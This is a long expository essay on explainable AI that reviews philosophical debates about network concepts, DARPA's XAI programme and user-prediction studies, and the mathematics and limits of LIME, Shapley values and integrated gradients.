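In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a system that looks for the cause of falling lifespans and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. Whatever connects these may not correspond to any human concept. They consider using the closest concept we have, or adopting a new word for whatever the system picks out and trying to learn it from examples. The closest concept would probably give wrong predictions in some cases. If we tried to learn the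 new word, we would face the same problem the network did, because the examples would fit more than one rule.

### Explaining people without studying their brains

Cappelen and Dever end their book by observing that humans have always explained and justified their actions without knowing anything about the neural networks in their heads. Explanation therefore doesn't require knowledge of internal computation. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant, in which case studying a network's computation would be the wrong way to make AI explainable.

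This further step does not follow. Drivers can explain why they stopped at a red light without knowing how brakes work, but the brakes matter if the car fails to stop. Similarly, Lucie's bank might justify an ordinary refusal without examining how SmartCredit works internally, but still need to do so to find out why it gives strange scores to one group of customers.

The observation about people may not show that such knowledge is unnecessary for networks. When a colleague says that she took an umbrella because the sky was dark, we can predict that she will probably take one on other dark mornings and that a painting of a storm won't make her take one. We can predict this because our senses and needs are similar to hers and we learned to use words in similar ways. Cappelen and Dever themselves emphasise that networks have had no childhood and describe them as more alien than the aliens of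 science fiction. The stranger a system is, the less we can rely on the background knowledge that makes short human explanations informative.

### Rabbits, wolves and snow

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, gives a different argument for pessimism, based partly on W. V. O. Quine. Quine imagined a linguist who sees a speaker of an unknown language point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or an animal in that position. Demichelis thinks the same problem arises in training a network. If every wolf in the training pictures stands in snow, the network may learn to apply the label "wolf" to snow.

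The other part of the argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people learn words by using them in particular situations, which he called language games. A list of rules could not replace this practice because each rule would need another rule to interpret it, the same regress that Kripke's sceptic found in instructions for counting. Demichelis concludes that we can never fully state the rules by which a network applies its labels, and that asking why it calls one object a cat and another a dog "seems doomed to failure". Demichelis still considers partial interpretations useful, and thinks a liberal society must attempt them because these systems can discriminate against people.

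The wolf example is less troubling than this conclusion suggests, because a picture of a wolf on grass would quickly show whether the network responds to the animal or the background. Quine also proposed meanings for "gavagai" that are harder to rule out, such as "undetached rabbit parts", which are present whenever a rabbit is. No picture could show one without the other, so the difference could never change a network's answer, and someone who only wants to predict the answers can ignore it.

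The regress of rules also matters less for prediction than for correctness, because a network multiplies by its weights without having to interpret them first. As with quus, the weights determine the network's answers but not which answers would be correct.

Demichelis is right that a useful explanation leaves things out, and illustrates this with Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose mapmakers produce a map as large as the empire, which later generations find useless. However, a road map without footpaths can still get a driver to the next town. Every usable explanation is incomplete, but we can't infer from that how often a particular one will mislead.

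### The same meaning with different answers

What a category means can vary independently of which inputs trigger it. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce a second detector with exactly the same weights as StopSignDetector. Nobody trained it, labelled pictures for it or gave it a job. An externalist who relies on history or function would have to say that its light does not mean "stop sign", even though it would blink at exactly the same pictures. Conversely, two detectors trained identically except for the random seed could respond differently to new pictures, even though their lights would mean the same thing.

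The content "stop sign" applies to every stop sign, including those the detector misses. But the extension of the detector's category, in the sense used here, is the set of pictures that make the light blink. Cappelen and Dever point out that an adversarial image causes a misclassification only if the network is a stop sign detector. External facts settle whether it is one, but the weights determine S, which determines when the light blinks. So we can accept externalism about content and still study the network's computation to find out how it will treat new pictures.

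External facts can also help with prediction. If we know that engineers trained the detector on stop signs, we can reasonably expect it to blink at an ordinary one. Researchers also use external facts when they name something inside a network, because they usually have to see which inputs activate it. But these facts are evidence about the detector's behaviour, and they can mislead us about how it will respond to an unusual picture even when we are right about what its light means.

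### Looking for concepts and common causes

Freiesleben proposes two criteria for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. The evidence that single units represent human concepts is weak by these criteria. David Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the regions of pictures that activated a unit with the regions people had labelled with a concept, dividing the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered. They counted anything above 4% as a match, and the best examples they showed reached only 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane".

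A follow-up study found that removing units reduced performance on a category by only about 8% on average, although the loss reached 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence against the claim that these units represent the concepts. But a network that spreads a concept over many units might lose a few without much damage, so the result does not show that the network lacks the concept. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, without storing them in single units.

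Budding looks for a shared mechanism, which need not be a single unit. On Martin Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge only if its inputs and outputs are about something, inputs with similar meanings share a property that the system can detect, and a common mechanism produces the answers to them. Two networks might both correctly say which city a landmark is in, one by memorising a separate answer to every question about the Eiffel Tower and the other by using the same mechanism for all these questions.

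The two networks could give identical answers to every question asked so far. Quine asked in 1970 how anyone could tell which of the many rules that fit a speaker's behaviour actually guides the speaker. Budding replies that we can tell by intervening on the network. Changing a shared mechanism should change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one memorised answer should leave the others unchanged.

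Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions, because their activations for a word vary with its context. "Coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition so that the patterns only have to be similar. The relaxed condition fits language models better, but it leaves open how similar a new question must be for the network to handle it with the same mechanism, which anyone trying to predict the network's answer would need to know.

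Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers to reworded questions mostly changed too, while its answers about unrelated facts mostly did not. Budding regards this as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge, but reports that Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) could make such edits about equally well in other parts of the network. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model normally stores the fact. Budding's account also doesn't require a shared mechanism to be described in words. Researchers could find that the answers to two questions depend on the same mechanism, and correctly predict that changing it will alter both, before anyone knows what it represents.

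## Explanation programmes and the test of user prediction

Researchers can test an explanation without settling what a network's categories mean. They show people the explanation, give them new inputs, and compare people's guesses about the model's answers with its actual answers. This tests simulatability, the degree to which an explanation lets an observer predict the model's outputs. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described such tests in 2017, the same year DARPA began a four-year research programme on explainable AI. DARPA promised that the programme would help users understand how AI systems would behave in future, but the programme seldom used prediction as the measure of success.

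### Two ways to test prediction

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the model's output for an altered input. For example, someone might see a photograph of a cow in a pasture, the model's answer "cow" and a heat map that highlights the grass, and then have to predict the answer for the same photograph with sand in place of the grass.

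Both forms come closer than a satisfaction survey to supporting a claim about new cases, because they check the person's prediction against the model's output. But a person can score well without understanding the model, for example when the explanation contains the answer. LIME, a popular feature attribution method, reports the model's predicted probability along with its feature scores, so a person who sees a LIME explanation of the test input can read off the output.

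People can also score well without using the explanation. If a model labels 90% of animal photographs correctly, anyone who recognises the animals and assumes that the model does too will predict 90% of its answers. Researchers can lower this score to 50% by choosing test photographs so that the model is wrong on half of them. They also need to test people without explanations, because only the difference between the scores with and without them, called the uplift, is due to the explanation.

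The new inputs should also include diagnostic cases, such as the cow on the beach. Without them, a user with the wrong explanation could still get a perfect score.

### What DARPA promised

Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for teams that might apply for funding, listed questions that users of machine learning could not answer, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" A user of an explainable system would be able to say "I know when you fail". The explanations would account for individual decisions and also "convey an understanding of how the system will behave in the future". The briefing used "perhaps" when it said that users could correct the system's mistakes, but did not qualify what it said about predicting the system's behaviour.

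DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the promise, and Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, include it in DARPA's definition of explainable AI. They give the example of an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to understand how it makes decisions in order to use it properly on future missions.

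DARPA funded eleven teams to build explainable systems. The briefing had suggested budgets of $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. The teams followed three strategies. Some modified neural networks to learn features people could recognise or to produce explanations alongside their answers. Some used models with a more readable structure. Others treated a finished model as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its answers on many inputs. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

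There were two kinds of challenge problem. In data analytics, a system picked out events of interest from large collections of video, images and text, and an analyst decided which of its recommendations to pursue. In autonomy, a system learned to carry out simulated missions, for example with a drone. It explained its behaviour afterwards, and an operator decided which future tasks to give it. The analyst could often check a recommendation against the evidence, but the operator had to decide before the system acted, so the autonomy problems depended more directly on the user's ability to predict what the system would do.

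### What the programme measured

Gunning and Aha list five measures of an explanation's effectiveness: its quality by set criteria, users' satisfaction with it, their understanding of the system, their performance on a task, and whether they trust the system when they should. Understanding includes the "ability to predict the system's decisions/behavior in new situations". A team could therefore report success on the other four measures without asking anyone to predict an output. Of those four, appropriate trust is the closest to prediction, but a user can know that a system is unreliable at night without knowing what it will do then.

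The evaluation plan had good controls. Users would work with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and with a leading system that could not produce explanations. DARPA had intended to test the teams on common problems in the second phase, but the programme let them explore a wider range instead, and the Naval Research Laboratory scored the design of their user studies. This made sense for a programme looking for new ideas, but it meant that no single prediction test compared the eleven teams' methods.

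The programme's user studies were unusually large for the field. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who took over as programme manager in 2019, lists 12,700 participants. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked unsupervised, many of them online. These figures cover studies of every kind, so they do not show how many people tried to predict what a system would do.

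Several of the results in Turek's slides concern trust or accuracy rather than whether users can predict a system's answers. The Berkeley team found that people trusted a self-driving system more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. Another Berkeley technique compared the evidence behind a classifier's answer with evidence from its training. This raised accuracy on pictures of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%, but more accurate answers are not necessarily easier to predict.

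One study in the slides did involve prediction. A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they predicted the condition itself. They had apparently learned something about the algorithm besides what they knew about lungs, but the comparison does not show how much the examples contributed. Measuring that would require scores from radiologists who predicted the algorithm's answers without seeing the examples.

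Carnegie Mellon's work on poisoned classifiers took a different approach to new cases, using explanations to suggest which inputs to test. An attacker poisons a classifier by tampering with its training so that it gives a wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears. The team's tool let a person generate altered images that suggested possible triggers, then test those triggers on the classifier to confirm or refute them. As of September 2020, people with the tool did better than automated detectors alone.

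### Predicting a game-playing agent

The most direct test of the 2016 promise came from the programme's team at Oregon State University. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe a simple strategy game in which an AI agent controls a tank and chooses which of four surrounding quadrants to attack. The 124 participants predicted the agent's choice at each of 14 decisions. After each prediction they saw the actual choice, and everyone outside the control group also saw an explanation of it. The explanations could therefore help only with later predictions.

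One group saw heat maps of the agent's attention, another saw bars showing the agent's predicted reward for each action, and a third saw both. The bars helped prediction more than the heat maps did, but every group's results varied greatly from one decision to the next. No group showed evidence of improving over the session.

Participants also wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the group given both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher on this task than the control group. They could describe the agent better but could not consistently predict what it would do. The written descriptions alone would have made the combined explanation look successful.

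Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its game. They built a new agent that chose among possible moves by predicting their consequences. The tree of moves it considered was a complete record of how it reached each decision. In a study of 22 students, those who could explore the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from those who saw only the immediate options. However, the tree records how the agent made one decision without giving a rule for predicting the next, and the study counted statements rather than correct predictions.

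The team then tested a procedure for using the explanations, adapted from the after-action review that the US Army developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. People say what they expect to happen in the next few rounds of the game, watch the rounds, describe what happened and why, and suggest improvements. People who followed this procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations but no procedure. Those who followed it also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct, so the extra reports were not just a result of being asked more questions.

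Both groups had the same explanations, so the study shows the value of the procedure rather than of the explanations. Participants looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning, but a person who finds a flaw may still not know when it will next affect a move. Dodge and colleagues conclude that explaining an AI system is a kind of teaching, and that if the goal is to help people interpret a system, it may be better to measure interpretation than prediction. That is reasonable when the goal is open, but DARPA had already chosen one that included future behaviour.

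### What the programme concluded

According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable for unusual cases. This last finding is the closest to the promise about future behaviour, since users most need a warning in unusual cases. But an explanation can help someone notice a mistake after the system has made it without helping them predict it.

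The psychology team had also hoped to build a computational model to predict which explanations would work, but this proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. When the programme ended in 2021, its managers saw no universal solution and thought researchers still had much to learn about measuring whether an explanation works.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, an account by one of the programme's teams, reports that many agents that seemed to perform very well were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. If a small change to the situation makes an agent act quite differently, even a clear, short summary of its past behaviour will mislead users, and this failure is due as much to the agent as to the explanation method.

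Studies with people remained uncommon elsewhere in the field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* describes how researchers searched for explainable AI papers that made claims about people and checked whether those claims had been tested with human participants.

### Film reviews and incomes

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to isolate the effect of explanations on users' predictions. Their study was not part of the XAI programme, though another DARPA programme partly funded it. They recruited 32 undergraduates and trained neural networks on two tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and predicting from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

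In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. The student then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The new inputs never came with explanations. The model was wrong on half of the inputs in this test. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's answers to altered inputs, first without and then with explanations of its answers to the original inputs. Half of the alterations changed the model's answer.

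They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, which fits a simple weighted formula to the model's answers near one input
- Anchor, which finds a short rule that makes the same answer very likely
- a prototype method, which shows the most similar of a set of learned examples
- a decision-boundary method, which edits the input step by step until the answer changes
- a composite of the other four.

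Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the model's answers on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8 points, but raised it by only 1.0 point on reviews. The prototype method improved counterfactual prediction by 9.5 points, while its estimated effect on forward prediction was slightly negative. Hase and Bansal give 20 estimates, ten grouped by task and ten by type of test, and only the 11.3-point and 9.5-point gains are statistically significant at the 5% level. If none of the methods worked, we would still expect about one such result by chance. The margins of error are also too wide to rule out useful effects from the other methods.

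One of their examples shows how an explanation can fit the original case but not help users predict the model's answer to an altered one. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made this answer very likely. The altered review began "A teary film", so the rule no longer applied and gave students no reason to expect the model's new answer, "negative". After seeing one of the explanations, students predicted correctly in only 7 of 13 attempts. Anchor had found a sufficient condition for the original answer, but predicting the effect of removing a word requires knowing whether the word was necessary.

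Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. The composite explanations were among the highest rated, yet they raised students' accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points.

### Predicting an image classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that Hase and Bansal's students always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could have improved the second score. Practice cannot have helped much, since several methods produced almost no change. Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning each participant to a single condition.

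The experiments had 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, a participant saw five training images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new images. Some participants also saw heat maps of the training images from one of six feature attribution methods, but nobody saw heat maps of the new images. A control group saw maps of the parts of each picture that naturally catch the eye, made without reference to the classifier, to test whether any colourful overlay helped by making people pay more attention.

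The classifiers had three tasks. One distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass, because the researchers had trained it on biased pictures. Another distinguished two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart. The third was a standard image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal tasks, the classifier got half of the pictures shown wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions, for selected conditions.

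| Heat map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The husky result is good evidence that an explanation can reveal what a model relies on to classify new cases. Grad-CAM's heat maps helped people work out from 15 pictures that the background mattered, and people could then predict the classifier's answers to pictures they had not seen, including its mistakes. None of the six methods significantly improved people's predictions for the foxes. Grad-CAM scored highest on huskies and lowest on foxes, so success on one task was a poor guide to success on the other.

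Researchers usually compare attribution methods by a faithfulness score rather than by how well users can predict the model. To compute one common score, they remove the pixels that a method ranks as most important and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Colin and colleagues found that such scores did not predict how useful a method was to people. If anything, methods with higher scores were slightly less useful. This does not mean that unfaithful explanations are better, because the scores depend on how researchers remove pixels, and a faithful map can still be too complicated for a person to learn from.

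Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of an image a classifier uses but not what it responds to in them. A map that highlights the ears of both species does not reveal whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or colour. They found that the methods were less useful in tasks where the highlighted regions looked more alike across categories, and that these regions looked most alike for the two foxes. There were only three tasks, so other differences between them could also explain the pattern. But the explanation fits the husky result, since a person who sees a highlighted patch of snow can easily tell what the classifier is responding to.

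### When the explanation is correct

If an explanation doesn't help, either the method has misdescribed the model or people cannot use a correct description. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these possibilities by inventing a classifier whose rule they knew. Each of their 200 participants saw wavy lines with a highlighted stretch. The classifier answered A if the decisive part of the line was a peak and B if it was a valley. The lines had many other peaks and valleys, so people needed the highlighting to find the decisive one.

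For one group, the highlighting covered the decisive part of the line, apart from some added noise. For three other groups, it overlapped with that part only partially. After 20 practice rounds in which they learned the AI's answers, participants predicted 20 more answers from highlighted lines. Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct highlighting, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap, but a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference.

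Even with correct highlighting, many people stayed close to chance while others did very well. The highlighting showed them where to look, and the feedback gave them a chance to learn what to look for, but only some did. The results from Baer and colleagues show that a faithful explanation may be of little use to many recipients. They do not measure how much the highlighting helped, because the study had no group without it.

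Only 14 of the 51 people in that group named peaks or valleys when asked what the AI had used, and 31 named something else, such as the overall trend. Some of those who described the wrong pattern had still predicted accurately. They may have known more than they could put into words, or they may have relied on a spurious cue that happened to work for these lines, in which case their predictions could fail on lines of a different kind.

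The form of an explanation also has to suit the model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained one small network to judge wines by six chemical measurements and another to sort mushrooms by six physical features. They approximated each network with a list of weights and with a tree of if-then rules, and gave 340 people the weights, the rules or both. The weights helped most with the wines, where each measurement pushed the answer steadily one way, and the rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the relationship was less regular.

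Participants were less accurate when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them, but there was no such difference with the weights. They also found it harder to alter an input to change the network's answer than to predict its answer to a given input. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of users that reproduced most of these results. *CoAX* (2026) takes a similar approach to feature attribution, partly to reduce the need for expensive experiments with people. Simulated users would also need testing on new explanations, since a model of how people read one kind may not hold for another. Researchers now also run prediction tests on language models' explanations of themselves, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

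### Public programmes since XAI

European public money has also supported this kind of research. The publicly funded Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute helped pay for the experiments by Colin and colleagues, together with the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation. The regional government of Valencia supported one of the researchers.

The White House returned to the subject in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the passage reproduced by Insurance Journal (2025), the plan says that technologists often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which can make a system's behaviour hard to predict. It calls for fundamental breakthroughs so that the country can use AI where lives are at stake. The reasoning, as in 2016, is that explaining past outputs would help predict new ones, but the Oregon State results suggest that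 a breakthrough in explanation would not automatically make systems predictable.

Under the plan, DARPA was to lead a technology programme on interpretability, methods for controlling AI systems and their robustness against attack, working with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Breaking Defense reported that the same part of the plan calls for "AI Hackathons", in which outside experts attack government systems and report what they find. These events could reveal how a system behaves on unusual inputs even if nobody can explain why it behaves that way.

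The instruction to DARPA led to a programme called AI Forge. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026), published in June, says the programme will concentrate on basic research that is needed for national security and that commercial laboratories are not already doing. DARPA has set out 15 research challenges and asked universities what they could contribute. It planned to open a forum in the summer of 2026 where universities would work with the companies that build the most advanced models. It hopes early public research will reduce the risk enough for those companies to invest in the same problems. AI Forge is aimed first at the people who build the models, whereas XAI was designed for analysts and operators who had to make decisions.

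## Feature attribution: which parts of an input mattered

Many of the explanations in these user studies were feature attributions. Researchers have not agreed on what it means for part of an input to "contribute" to an output, so every method needs its own definition. Three of the best-known methods, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, all compare the input with altered versions of it. The choice of those versions limits what we can learn from the scores about new cases.

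### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output by running the model on altered copies of the input. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cow in a field "cow". LIME then works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
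3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability it gives to "cow".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Find the simple formula that best reproduces the recorded probabilities from a few of the patches.

Let z be one of the copies, f(z) the network's probability for it, and z′ a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one. LIME looks for a weighted sum g(z′) = w · z′ that makes

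Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

as small as possible, with no more than K of the weights in w different from zero. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original x grows. A large positive weight on a patch of grass means that, among these copies, the network was more confident of "cow" when the grass was visible.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME cannot explain some model behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch is responsible for the label, so greying out patches cannot reveal the reason. LIME also explains a photograph using the network's outputs on greyed-out copies, which are unlike ordinary training photographs. A patch may therefore score highly only because of how the network responds to grey shapes.

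### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the features. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start at the baseline and put the features in some order.
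2. Switch the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, recording how much the output changes each time.
3. Repeat this for every possible order.
4. Average the changes recorded for each feature.

As a formula, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are switched on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

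In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed Shapley values as a common standard for attribution, under the name SHAP. They proved that, within a broad class of methods, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds more.

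Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP defines f(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the values in S. In practice, software often fills in the other features from training examples, as if the features were independent. This can combine an age of 19 with 30 years of work experience, and the model's output for that impossible person affects the score.

### Integrated gradients

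A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a simple function to show how gradients can mislead. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole way from a baseline to the input. For photographs the baseline is usually a black image, so the method in effect brightens the picture step by step and adds up the gradients. The score of feature i is

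IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the input, x′ the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations give a good approximation. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which Shapley values share.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel scores zero whatever the network does with it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. A black cow's coat could therefore determine the network's classification and still appear dark on the heat map.

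Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both use the same baseline. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first number a score of 1 and the second 0, while Shapley values give both ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. There are proofs that integrated gradients are the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance.

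### Different models with the same scores

Two models can receive identical scores and still treat a new input differently. Suppose each model takes two numbers and ignores the second:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁(2 − x₁).

Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. To find the Shapley values, we switch on the features in both possible orders. Switching on x₁ raises the output by 1 in either order, and switching on x₂ changes nothing. For both models, the Shapley values are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

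Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path from the baseline to the input. The slope of f with respect to x₁ is always 1. The slope of g with respect to x₁ is 2 − 2x₁, which falls steadily from 2 at the baseline to 0 at the input, so its average is also 1. Both models have zero slope with respect to x₂, so their integrated gradients are again 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

If x₁ rises to 2, however, f returns 2 and g returns 0. Even at x₁ = 1.1, close to the original input, f has risen to 1.1 and g has fallen to 0.99. The scores correctly divide up the change in output from the baseline to the input, but the user wanted to know what happens at other inputs. LIME would also fail to distinguish the models if it switched features off by setting them to zero, because f and g agree on every combination of zeros and ones. The plain gradient at the input does distinguish them, since it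 is 1 for f and 0 for g.

The same problem can affect new combinations of familiar parts. Let x₁ be 1 if a picture shows a cow's shape and x₂ be 1 if it shows grass. One model returns x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both are present, and another returns (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each adds ½. For a cow on grass, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give ½ to the cow and ½ to the grass for both models. But for a cow on a beach, the first model returns 0 and the second returns ½.

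Separate scores for combinations of features would distinguish these two models. According to Jessica Hullman's 2023 statistics blog post about a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, Shapley values that score combinations recover the model faithfully if they include combinations as large as the largest group of features that interact in it. This works for simple models, but 20 features form more than a million groups, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels.

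### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are general. Their paper, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, asks whether a user can tell from an attribution how a model's output changes when one feature moves within some range around its current value. The main theorem rests on four assumptions:

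- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline.
- The method is linear, which here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the user asks about.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

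SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. A case with one feature and one baseline point shows why the theorem holds. Completeness forces the score to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. We can leave the model unchanged near the input and change its output farther away, at the baseline, to produce any score we like, so any behaviour near the input is compatible with any score.

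"No better than random guessing" here means that sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Sensitivity is the probability that the user says yes when the model does respond, and specificity is the probability that the user says no when it does not. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each on the model for which it is lowest. A user who ignores the attribution and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. By the theorem, no way of reading the attribution can raise the sum above 1.

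This rules out a guarantee, but users may still do better than chance with the models they meet in practice. For example, a user who knew that the model was linear could work out its behaviour from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions showed which direction raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images. However, the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually read a heat map by its larger regions.

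A study of cancer trials treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That inference isn't safe in general. The function x₁(1 − x₁) equals 0 at both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, so with those values as baseline and input, x₁ has a Shapley value of zero, even though the function equals 0.25 at x₁ = 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to run the model on nearby inputs and look at the answers. If the output can't change faster than some known rate L, then n random queries will detect an effect of size ε within a range δ with probability

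1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they will never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply when features change together, and for ten features they estimate about 20,000 queries. Knowing L does not rescue complete and linear attributions, which still have no guarantee better than chance.

A user who already has a diagnostic case, such as the photograph of the cow on the beach, can query the network directly. But the user has to think of the beach first. Feature attribution can help with this step, since in its best-known successes it drew attention to a cue.

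### Snow, newsgroup headers and a copyright tag

In the original study of huskies and wolves, from the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions on new photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mislabelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue.

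No group looked at the pictures again without explanations, so some of the students might have noticed the snow just from the second look. The later husky experiment by Colin and colleagues included such a group and also found that explanations helped.

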